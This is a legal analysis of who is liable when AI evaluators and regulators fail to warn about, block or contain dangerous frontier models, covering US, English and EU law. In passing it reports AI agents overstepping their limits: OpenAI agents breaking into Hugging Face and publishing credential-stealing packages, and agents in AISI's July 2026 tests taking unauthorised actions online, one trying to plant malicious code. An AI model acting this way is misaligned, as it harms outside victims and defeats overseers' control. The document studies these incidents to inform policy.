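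In California, a private verifier is more exposed to liability than a public office that makes the same finding. The immunities in the Government Code do not protect the verifier, and its signed approval gives claimants something to rely on, whereas the office mostly receives confidential reports and approves nothing. The agency that registers auditors must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, which reduces the risk that people will treat it as a promise.

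The gap is narrower in New York. A verifier there could not rely on the special-duty rule, but in *Espinal v Melville Snow Contractors* (2002) the Court of Appeals held that a contractor rarely owes a duty to people outside its contract. The exceptions are when the contractor creates or worsens a danger, when the injured person relied on its continued work, and when it has completely taken over the client's duty to keep premises safe. A verifier that stayed silent would probably not meet any of these exceptions.

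If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its immunity intact, licensed verifiers would avoid most of this extra liability. Patients might then be unable to collect from the verifier or the government, and would have to sue the developer or the criminals.

A state that relies on private verifiers instead of its own testers may give victims a better legal claim, but against a defendant with much less money. Neither Californian law requires verifiers to carry insurance, and a specialist testing firm with a few dozen employees could go bankrupt long before it had paid for damage at five hospitals.

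## The European Commission as regulator of general-purpose AI

The European Commission has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack, and has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Developers do not need its approval before a release, but it is closer than either to the institute in the hospital example that could have blocked the model. Anyone who sued the Commission for leaving a dangerous model on the market would have to do so in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, and would probably lose, because the AI Act lets the Commission act but hardly ever requires it to.

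### Powers and duties under the AI Act

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National regulators can ask the Commission to act but cannot enforce these rules themselves.

The European Commission's mildest power, under *Article 91*, is to request a developer's technical documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. The developer must supply them. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may also test the model itself if this information is not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. It can ask for the source code and appoint independent experts.

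Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not set that condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". If a developer offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

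Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a developer that ignores its request up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet.

One of the Commission's two sources of warnings is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers in response, but doesn't have to. The AI Office can lawfully decide not to act, but under a 2025 regulation it "shall evaluate" each alert and make that decision within two weeks of receiving a complete one, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts*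 (2025).

The second source is the developers. Article 55 requires those with the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A single death makes an incident serious, so the attack on the five hospitals would count, although it might fall below the thresholds in the American state laws. The finding that the model *could* attack hospitals would not be a serious incident, because the definition covers only harm that has already happened.

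| Provision | What the Commission or AI Office may do | What it must do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 (incidents) | Not specified | Not specified | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Article 90 (alerts) | Use its powers to look into an alert | Evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to act, under the 2025 regulation | Nothing |
| Article 91 (information) | Request documents and information | Give the developer its legal basis, purpose and deadline | Supply the information |
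| Article 92 (evaluation) | Test a model and request access to it | Consult the board of member states' representatives; give reasons for requesting access | Give access |
| Article 93 (measures) | Request changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Base any request to reduce a risk on an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern; respect the developer's procedural rights | Comply or risk a fine |
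| Article 101 (fines) | Fine the developer | Disclose its preliminary findings and hear the developer first | Nothing further |

As in the FRONTIER Act, most of the regulator's duties under these provisions protect the developer. None of them requires the Commission to warn a hospital, and Article 78 restricts what it can disclose.

### How the Commission has used its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI reported the July attack on Hugging Face, though it is not clear that the Act required it to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, points out that lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the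 models inside them. The Hugging Face attack caused no deaths, and the definition's reference to property seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but they do not bind the courts.

It was also unclear which models the Act covers. The attack came mainly from an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the Act may apply only to models on the EU market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July during the incident, also took part, and Herbosch thinks its involvement is the more natural reason for the report.

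In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded the RubyGems software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company sent no formal report about it. The AI Office knew about the incident by then and was in contact with OpenAI, but a regulator that depends on reports will sometimes learn of a danger late, or from the press.

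According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. One set went to developers that the Commission has not named and covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may decline to answer a simple request under EU competition law, but Article 91 of the AI Act has no such exception, and the Mondaq article treats the requests as legally binding.

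*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. The Commission reportedly found the companies' voluntary answers inadequate and asked for more. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to accidents during pre-release testing. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a Commission official replied that it can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction by then.

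The Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will therefore increasingly have first-hand knowledge of dangers, which would matter in a lawsuit. The Commission also prefers to talk with developers before using its formal powers, and calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice". If sued, it could cite this approach to explain why it left a model on the market during the talks.

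### Claiming damages from the EU

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to make good any damage its institutions cause in carrying out their duties. Claimants have five years to sue in the EU's General Court. National courts cannot hear these claims.

The modern test comes from *Bergaderm v Commission* (2000). A French company made a sun oil containing bergamot essence, which includes substances suspected of causing cancer. The Commission restricted those substances in sun products, and the company, which went into liquidation, blamed the Commission for its losses. The EU Court of Justice rejected the claim. It held that claimants have to prove all of the following:

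- The institution broke a rule meant to confer rights on individuals, and the breach was sufficiently serious.
- The claimant suffered actual damage.
- The breach directly caused that damage.

A breach is sufficiently serious if the institution "manifestly and gravely" disregarded the limits of its discretion. If it had little or no discretion, breaking the rule may be enough.

An EU institution is liable for failing to act only if it also broke a legal obligation to act. The court held this in *Odigitria v Council and Commission* (1995), where a Greek fishing company sued after Guinea-Bissau seized its trawler in disputed waters.

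Suppose the five hospitals are in France, and the AI Office has tested the model, knows the developer's repair is only partial, and leaves the model on the market. The hospitals' first problem is that under Article 93 the Commission "may" request a withdrawal but does not have to. *Stovin v Wise* would create the same problem in England. The hospitals could argue that the danger was so serious that withdrawal was the only lawful choice. Under German administrative law, an authority's discretion can shrink in this way, but no EU court appears to have held the Commission liable for failing to restrict a product on that basis.

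Even if the court accepted that the Commission had a duty, the Commission would argue that the breach was not serious enough. Judging a frontier model is technically difficult, and the EU courts give institutions wide latitude in such fields. Christoph describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that its staff supervising general-purpose AI grow to at least 160 by 2030. Limited staff might excuse a slow evaluation but would be a poor excuse for ignoring the results once it was complete.

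The hospitals would have a stronger case on damage than in England, because EU law can compensate purely financial loss. They could claim their lost income and recovery costs without having to show an assumption of responsibility.

Causation would be hard to prove. After the outbreak of mad cow disease, relatives of people in France who had died of its human form sued the Council and the Commission for reacting too slowly and too weakly. In *É.R. v Council and Commission* (2006), the court dismissed their claim because they had not shown that earlier or stricter measures would have prevented the infections. The hospitals would have to show that the developer would have obeyed a request to withdraw the model, that the criminals did not already have a copy, and that they could not have used another model instead. The first two points would be fairly easy to show if the model ran only on the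 developer's own servers. Whether the criminals could have used another model would depend on how much more capable this one was than other models.

### Failed supervision in *Peter Paul*

The main obstacle is that the broken rule must confer rights on individuals. In *Peter Paul v Germany* (2004), three people had lost deposits when a small Düsseldorf bank that did not belong to a deposit-guarantee scheme collapsed in 1997. A German court awarded each of them about €20,000 because Germany was late in introducing the guarantee that an EU directive required. They sued for the rest of their money, arguing that the banking regulator had supervised the bank badly.

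German law provided that the regulator worked only in the public interest, which ruled out the depositors' claim. They replied that EU banking directives gave them a right to proper supervision that German law could not take away. The directives listed depositor protection among their aims, but the Court of Justice held that this was not enough, because a law can impose duties on supervisors and be intended to protect a group without giving its members a right to damages when supervision fails. The court also noted that banking supervision is complex and must serve several interests at once, which is why many countries shield their financial supervisors from liability.

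Very little of that reasoning is specific to banks. Someone suing over a frontier model would also be a member of the public claiming that a regulator had poorly supervised a private company under a law with protective aims. The AI Office must likewise weigh safety against other interests, including innovation and the internal market.

*Peter Paul* concerned a national regulator, but the court also asks whether a rule confers rights on individuals when the claim is against the EU, and it deliberately brought the two tests together in *Bergaderm*. This weakens any argument by the hospitals that *Peter Paul* does not settle what the EU itself owes. They could better distinguish the case on the ground that EU law already entitled the depositors to a guarantee of part of their savings, and the depositors had won damages because Germany introduced it too late. The AI Act, by contrast, provides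 no fund for the victims of a dangerous model.

The court later allowed a claim based on a more specific duty. In *Kantarev v Balgarska Narodna Banka* (2018), a depositor had to wait months for his money after Bulgaria's central bank suspended payments at a failing bank. A directive gave the authorities five working days to determine that deposits were unavailable, and that determination would start the compensation process. The court held that this rule did confer rights on depositors, who could seek damages for the delay.

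This is the hospitals' best textual argument. If the scientific panel sent an alert about hospital software and the AI Office left it unread for two months, the Office would have broken a fixed deadline over which it had no discretion. But the rule in *Kantarev* led directly to payments to depositors, while an alert about a model leads only to a decision whether to investigate, and a punctual official could have decided on the first day not to. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim over the sexually violent offender for much the same reason.

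### Does the AI Act give rights to individuals?

The claimants' best argument starts with the Act's stated purpose, which includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition of systemic risk also refers to harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. These are interests of individuals, unlike the stability of a banking system. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court of Justice held that EU rules on approving cars protected individual buyers as well as the public, so the same rule can do both. The Court also accepted in *Schmitt* that certification of breast implants existed to protect patients.

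Patients' families could add a claim under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the right to life and binds the Commission directly. In *Ledra Advertising v Commission* (2016), people who had lost deposits in the rescue of Cyprus's banks sued the Commission for its role in negotiating the terms. They lost because the court found the measures proportionate, but it accepted that the Commission could have to pay damages for breaching the Charter. Charter rights that match Convention rights have the same meaning, so the families could rely on *Osman* and *Öneryıldız* before the EU courts in Luxembourg. They would have to bring their claim there because the EU has not joined the Convention and cannot be sued in Strasbourg.

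The Commission's reply would rest on *JP v Ministre de la Transition écologique* (2022). A man who lived in the Paris area claimed €21 million from France because illegal levels of air pollution had damaged his health. The court held that the EU directives, although they set precise limits to protect human health, protected the population as a whole and did not give individuals a right to damages. If a binding numerical limit on a pollutant does not give individuals that right, a provision under which the Commission "may" request the withdrawal of a model is even less likely to. The Mercedes case is also easy to distinguish, since each car buyer received a certificate that the car complied with the rules, and hospitals receive nothing from the AI Office.

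Legislation passed after *JP* strengthens the reply. In 2024 EU lawmakers adopted a new air-quality directive that does give people a right to compensation when authorities intentionally or negligently break certain rules. The AI Act, adopted the same year, contains no comparable right against the Commission.

*JP* weakens the Charter argument less than the argument from the Act's aims, because nobody disputes that the right to life belongs to individuals. The Charter argument's weakness is that the Commission in *Ledra* had taken part in the measures that harmed the depositors, whereas here it would have failed to stop a developer and some criminals. The families would therefore need evidence that the Commission knew of a real and immediate risk, the same difficulty they would face in a claim against AISI. They would have a much stronger argument than against AISI about what the Commission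 could have done, because it could have asked the developer to withdraw the model and fined it for refusing.

### Asking the court to make the Commission act

Under Article 265 of the same treaty, people who want a decision rather than money can sue an institution for failing to act. They must first call on the institution to act. If it has not stated its position within two months, they have another two months to sue. If the court finds that the institution broke the law by not acting, it can declare this, and the institution must then correct the failure.

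Individuals seldom get that far, because they have to show that the missing decision would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually. The Court of Justice has read "individually" very narrowly since *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), in which an importer of clementines challenged a decision on customs duties. The Court held that the decision did not concern him individually, because anyone could start importing clementines.

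The developer, not the French hospitals, would be the addressee of a Commission request to withdraw a model. The hospitals would have to show that the request affected them in a way that set them apart from everybody else. They would probably fail, since any organisation could buy the same software. A patient would have even less chance. The hospitals' case might be stronger if the vulnerable program had only ever had five customers and was no longer on sale.

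The Commission could also end the case by answering the letter. If it replied that it had considered the risk and preferred to continue its dialogue with the developer, it would have stated its position, so the hospitals could no longer complain of a failure to act. They would have to challenge the refusal under another article, which has similar rules on standing.

Businesses that build a developer's model into their own products are slightly better placed, because the Act gives them a right to complain to the AI Office about the developer's breaches. They could argue that this right entitles them to a proper answer, but it would not entitle them to have the model withdrawn. If criminals use a developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital has no such right, though it can still use the complaint tool that the AI Office has opened.

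Governments and the European Parliament can sue over a missing decision without showing that it concerns them. Sweden did so after the Commission missed a legal deadline of December 2013 for adopting scientific criteria to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully. France could bring a similar case for its hospitals if the AI Office ignored an alert from the scientific panel. It could probably force the Office to decide, but not to withdraw the model, because the Act leaves that choice to the Commission. The procedure would also be slow. The Commission would have two months just to respond to the formal request, and the criminals could attack the hospitals long before the court ruled.

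## Legal risks a public body runs by acting

Officials who warn the hospitals or stop the model face legal risks. A warning may reveal legally protected secrets, and a developer may sue if an unjustified block costs it weeks of sales. If the officials' own test harms somebody, they cannot rely on the omissions rule, which is their best defence in England.

### Secrecy laws and access agreements

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets or confidential business information without legal authority commits a crime. The employee can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, and loses their job. It is unclear whether the Act covers a finding that a model can attack hospital software, since CAISI's staff would have produced that finding themselves. CAISI's lawyers would still look for a statute or regulation that authorised a warning about the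 model, because that would remove the risk of prosecution.

In *Chrysler v Brown* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue directly under the Act but can ask a judge to stop an agency from releasing their information. They may also be able to claim compensation after a release. *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government might have to pay for revealing data it had explicitly promised by law to keep confidential. A developer could argue that a confidentiality clause in its agreement with CAISI was a similar promise.

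Leaking classified findings, such as a model's result on the NSA's benchmark, can be punished by up to ten years in prison. But Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets the head of an agency authorise emergency disclosure to people without security clearance if there is an imminent threat to life. A hospital's security staff could therefore receive a classified warning about such a threat, if the agency head approved it in time.

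In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offence for a government employee to disclose information without authority if the disclosure leads to a crime or is likely to. An AISI employee who published the hospital flaw on her own initiative could face up to two years in prison if criminals were likely to use what she wrote. The rules are stricter for intelligence officers, who commit an offence by disclosing anything about their intelligence work without authority, even if it does no harm. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that a former MI5 officer could not argue in his defence that his disclosures were in the public interest. He should have asked his superiors for permission and, if they refused, challenged their decision in court.

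The 1989 Act does not stop AISI from warning anyone, because officials may disclose information as part of their official duties. An employee is at risk, however, if she thinks her managers are wrong to stay silent and discloses the information herself.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect developers' trade secrets and source code, but it also preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to issue warnings. The Commission could therefore hardly cite it as a reason for telling the French hospitals nothing, though it would have to be careful about which details it disclosed. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Commission had given a drug company documents that allowed the company to identify an employee who had informed on it, and the Swiss police arrested him. The Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay for half of the damage he suffered, partly because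 it had failed to warn him of the danger.

AISI does not appear to have published its testing contracts with developers. If they contain confidentiality clauses, English law would probably still allow a limited warning. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist examined a man who had killed five people and found that he was still dangerous. The man's lawyers had commissioned the report and wanted to keep it private, but the psychiatrist sent it to the hospital detaining the man, and a copy went to the Home Office. The Court of Appeal held that the danger to the public justified the disclosure. The outcome would have been different if the psychiatrist had sold his story to a newspaper. By the same reasoning, AISI would run much less legal risk by telling the health service's security team about the flaw than by publishing the developer's documents.

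### Warnings that turn out to be harmful or wrong

Criminals can learn from a warning where to attack, and some organisations that receive it may be unable to act on it quickly. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the 2017 attack, but many organisations had not installed the fix by then. An English evaluator that published working instructions for an attack could not rely on the omissions rule, because it would have made the danger worse. It could still argue that the criminals caused the damage, but that argument is weak if helping criminals was the obvious risk of publishing.

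A public body can also be sued for warning about a danger that does not exist. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration told people to avoid certain raw tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak, and later concluded that peppers were the more likely source. A South Carolina tomato grower sued for about $15 million, but an appeals court rejected the claim under the discretionary function exception in *Seaside Farm v United States* (2016). Other growers sought compensation, arguing that the government had taken their property. They lost in *DiMare Fresh v United States* (2015) because the warning had not legally prevented anyone from selling tomatoes.

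An American developer whose sales fell after a mistaken warning about its model would face the same obstacles. In England it might sue for defamation. Officials have a good defence if they honestly give information to people who need it, such as the hospitals, but a press release is harder to defend.

### The intelligence agencies' duty to warn

American intelligence agencies already have a procedure for deciding whether to tell people about threats to their lives. Under *Intelligence Community Directive 191* (2015), an agency that obtains "credible and specific information" about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting that person. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and extends to threats against institutions and buildings.

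A senior officer can waive the duty if, for example, the victim already knows, there is no reasonable way to deliver the warning, or giving it would unduly endanger intelligence staff, sources or methods. The agency must record its decision and the reasons for any waiver. Under the directive, staff who are unsure whether the information meets the threshold should favour warning the victim.

The directive binds the NSA but not CAISSI, which is not an intelligence agency. It would not normally cover a test result, because showing that a model could attack hospitals doesn't show that anyone intends to. If the NSA intercepted messages in which criminals planned to shut down intensive-care machines at the five hospitals, it would have to consider a warning, even without knowing the patients' names. Officials might disagree about whether criminals who only wanted a ransom intended to injure anyone.

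Victims can do little to enforce the directive. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, two press-freedom groups asked American agencies for records showing whether they had known of a threat to him and considered warning him. In *Knight First Amendment Institute v CIA* (2021), an appeals court allowed the agencies to refuse even to confirm that such records existed. Because the directive uses mandatory language, a victim's family might argue that the discretionary function exception does not apply to an agency that ignored it. The family would still need to establish a duty under state law and obtain evidence of what the agency knew.

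### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has another procedure for flaws in software. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw may want to use it for spying, while the companies that run the software need a repair. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process makes agencies weigh these interests against each other. Under the rules that the White House published in 2017, it works like this:

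- The agency that found the flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA.
- Other agencies have five working days to reply if the flaw matters to their work.
- If they cannot agree on what to do, a board of officials from across the government decides, by majority vote if necessary.
- If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the software's maker, within seven working days if possible.
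- If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must look at the decision again within a year.

The process could help the hospitals if the evaluator's test uncovered a new flaw in their software. The software's maker could then repair it, which would protect the hospitals from every attacker, not only those with access to this model. But the process covers only flaws in products, so it would not require anyone to warn hospitals that a model was unusually good at exploiting publicly known flaws.

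There is also an exception for confidentiality agreements with private companies or foreign governments, which can restrict what the government discloses. A developer that volunteers for testing could therefore put a confidentiality clause in its agreement with CAISSI and keep some findings out of the ordinary process, although the agency would have to report them to the board's chair.

Outsiders cannot take a flaw to the board or appeal against its decisions. Congress requires an annual report on how many flaws agencies submit and disclose. According to the first public figures, the government disclosed 39 in the 2023 financial year. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, runs a similar process. An independent judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees it. This oversight protects the hospitals better than a purely internal review would, but it does not entitle them to a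 warning.

### How the government blocked two models in June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were suspended after the US government acted quickly on information about dangerous capabilities. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but never one this broad.

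The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's side, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that people could use the bypass to operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic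 had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The US Commerce Department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It removed the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks. That agreement does not settle whether the original danger justified an 18-day ban.

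### Was the order lawful?

Export law is an awkward basis for such an order because users never receive the model itself, only its answers to their questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce's rules distinguish "theoretical or potential access" to a technology from releasing it. Commerce also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

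Commerce has some reasonable replies, though they support restricting particular answers or users better than they support a ban on every foreigner. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers a model's answers if they help someone build or use tools for cyberattacks. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, not a Canadian who works for an American company.

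Four House members, two from each party, raised similar doubts with Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

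### Asking a judge to lift a block

Companies normally challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside an order that is arbitrary or exceeds an agency's powers. But the export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from this review, according to Midpage's summary of *Changji Esquel v Raimondo* (2022). A developer challenging an exempt decision would have to show that the Commerce Department had broken a clear and mandatory legal limit, which is much harder.

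The US Commerce Department restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the statute did not cover human-rights abuses, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the restriction in an opinion by Judge Katsas (2022). Anthropic would have a better argument than the textile company if the statute plainly excluded remote access, but a debatable reading would not be enough.

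Anthropic does not appear to have sued over the June order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did on 23 June. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was legal. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it could argue that there was nothing left for a judge to decide.

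A developer can also challenge a public body's actions under the Constitution, as Anthropic did in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", after it refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to answer their evidence before they acted (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

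The due-process ruling would help a developer that a regulator shut down without notice. Lin accepted that officials can act first in a real emergency, but they must show why they could not wait. A block with no notice would be much easier to defend if the evaluator had strong evidence that a model was about to help criminals attack hospitals. In the June dispute, a judge would want to know whether the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, as Sacks claimed. If it had, Anthropic would have had some warning, though not necessarily a fair chance to see and answer the evidence.

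The free-speech ruling is less useful because officials in the Pentagon case admitted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models, whereas the June order followed a report of a specific weakness. Anthropic could point out that Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, but a judge might still accept that Commerce was worried about cyberattacks.

Even a developer with a good case may get a ruling too late. Lin suspended the Pentagon measures about four weeks after they began, and issued her final judgment in August. At that speed, the June order would have ended before a judge could suspend it. Lin's order also awarded Anthropic no money for lost business.

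A statute proposed in War on the Rocks would put the burden of proof on the government. A restriction would lapse unless independent experts confirmed the danger and officials gave written reasons, both by set deadlines. This would protect developers better than the present law does, provided officials could still stop an urgent danger while the experts worked.

### Compensation for a wrongful block

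A developer will find it harder to win compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a rule that limits how someone uses property can count as a taking. To decide whether it does, courts normally follow *Penn Central v New York City* (1978) and consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took.

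An 18-day ban would rarely meet that test. In *Tahoe-Sierra v Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around a lake was not automatically a taking. Companies in sensitive trades should also expect restrictions. In *B-West Imports v United States* (1996), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by arms importers after the government revoked their permits to bring in Chinese weapons and ammunition. Anthropic's position was somewhat better because its models needed no licence when it released them.

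A developer that argues in one court that Commerce had no power over its model might also damage its takings claim in another. A court can reject a claim for compensation if the official had no authority to act at all, on the theory that the government itself did not take the property. Customers such as Legion are in an even weaker position. In *Omnia v United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a buyer lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

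A negligence claim would probably fail under the exceptions to the Federal Tort Claims Act.

In England, a regulator that wrongly shuts a business down does not normally owe it a duty of care. In *Jain v Trent Strategic Health Authority* (2009), officials persuaded a magistrate to close a nursing home without telling its owners. A tribunal later found no good reason for the emergency closure, but by then the business was ruined. The House of Lords rejected the owners' negligence claim because the power existed to protect the residents, and a duty to the owners could have discouraged officials from using it.

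Human-rights law offers a developer more than negligence law does. In 2009 the Treasury shut the Iranian Bank Mellat out of Britain's financial markets over fears that it was helping Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond first and had not properly explained why it singled out this bank when others posed a similar risk. The bank then claimed well over £1 billion in damages, and the government settled in 2019. A British AI regulator that blocked one model and left equally dangerous rivals on sale could face a similar claim. Anthropic's complaint about other public models would matter most in a claim of this kind.

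The European Commission can make a serious legal error and still pay little in damages. In 2001 it wrongly blocked a merger between the electrical companies Schneider and Legrand, and Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion. The EU courts agreed that the Commission had seriously violated Schneider's right to defend itself, but found that the violation had caused only a small part of its losses and awarded it €50,000.

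### AISI's tests in July 2026

An evaluator can also cause harm before it has warned or blocked anyone. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. They later found 19 such actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project, but a person working on the project spotted and rejected it.

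AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its staff stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the problem and contacted those affected, including GitHub, which hosts the project. AISI plans an outside review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It admitted that it had been too slow to reassess the risk of internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended limits.

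### Negligence when the evaluator's test causes the damage

Suppose a similar test had gone worse, and the agents had shut down computers at five British hospitals, and patients had died. This fourth variant of the hospital example is by far the easiest case for the patients' families to win.

The omissions rule does not protect AISI here, because its staff started the agents, gave them a target and connected them to the internet. The families are complaining about something AISI did, so the ordinary law of negligence would apply, as it did in *Robinson* when the police knocked over a passer-by.

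AISI might argue that the agents chose to attack the hospitals without being told to, but that defence is much stronger when the attacker is a human criminal. An AI agent is not a person in English law, so a judge would probably treat it more like a dangerous machine that somebody had left running. The test also needed to contain exactly this kind of model, one searching for any way to finish a difficult task.

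AISI's better defence is that it could not have foreseen the danger. It wrote that the behaviour went further than it had anticipated, and that other evaluators commonly used the same settings. A judge would take common practice seriously, but could still find the practice unreasonable. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, so the families would ask when AISI's staff learned of this and why they carried on. If AISI ran a test in the same way after July, the defence would be very unlikely to succeed, because AISI's own report describes the risk.

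The report would also give the families other useful evidence. In England an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, but a judge can consider a factual statement that monitoring was inadequate.

The hospitals might recover less than the families, since English negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. If the agents ruined physical equipment, the hospitals could claim for it and for the resulting losses. They might not recover much of the £40 million if the agents only made the computers unavailable for two weeks. The law is unsettled on whether corrupting data counts as damage to property. AISI could ask the developer to contribute if a defect in the model had helped cause the damage, although the developer would point out that AISI had asked for a version with fewer safeguards.

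The families could also claim under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They would not have to show that AISI knew of a criminal's plan, because the danger came from the state's own activity.

### Computer-misuse law

A test that goes wrong may look like a crime under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Act's most serious offence carries up to life imprisonment if an attack causes death or serious injury. But prosecutors must prove that the person knew they were acting without authorisation, and a researcher who started an approved exercise with no idea that the agent would attack a hospital would not have known this. She would be at much greater legal risk if she saw the agent enter the hospital's network and let it continue because the results were interesting.

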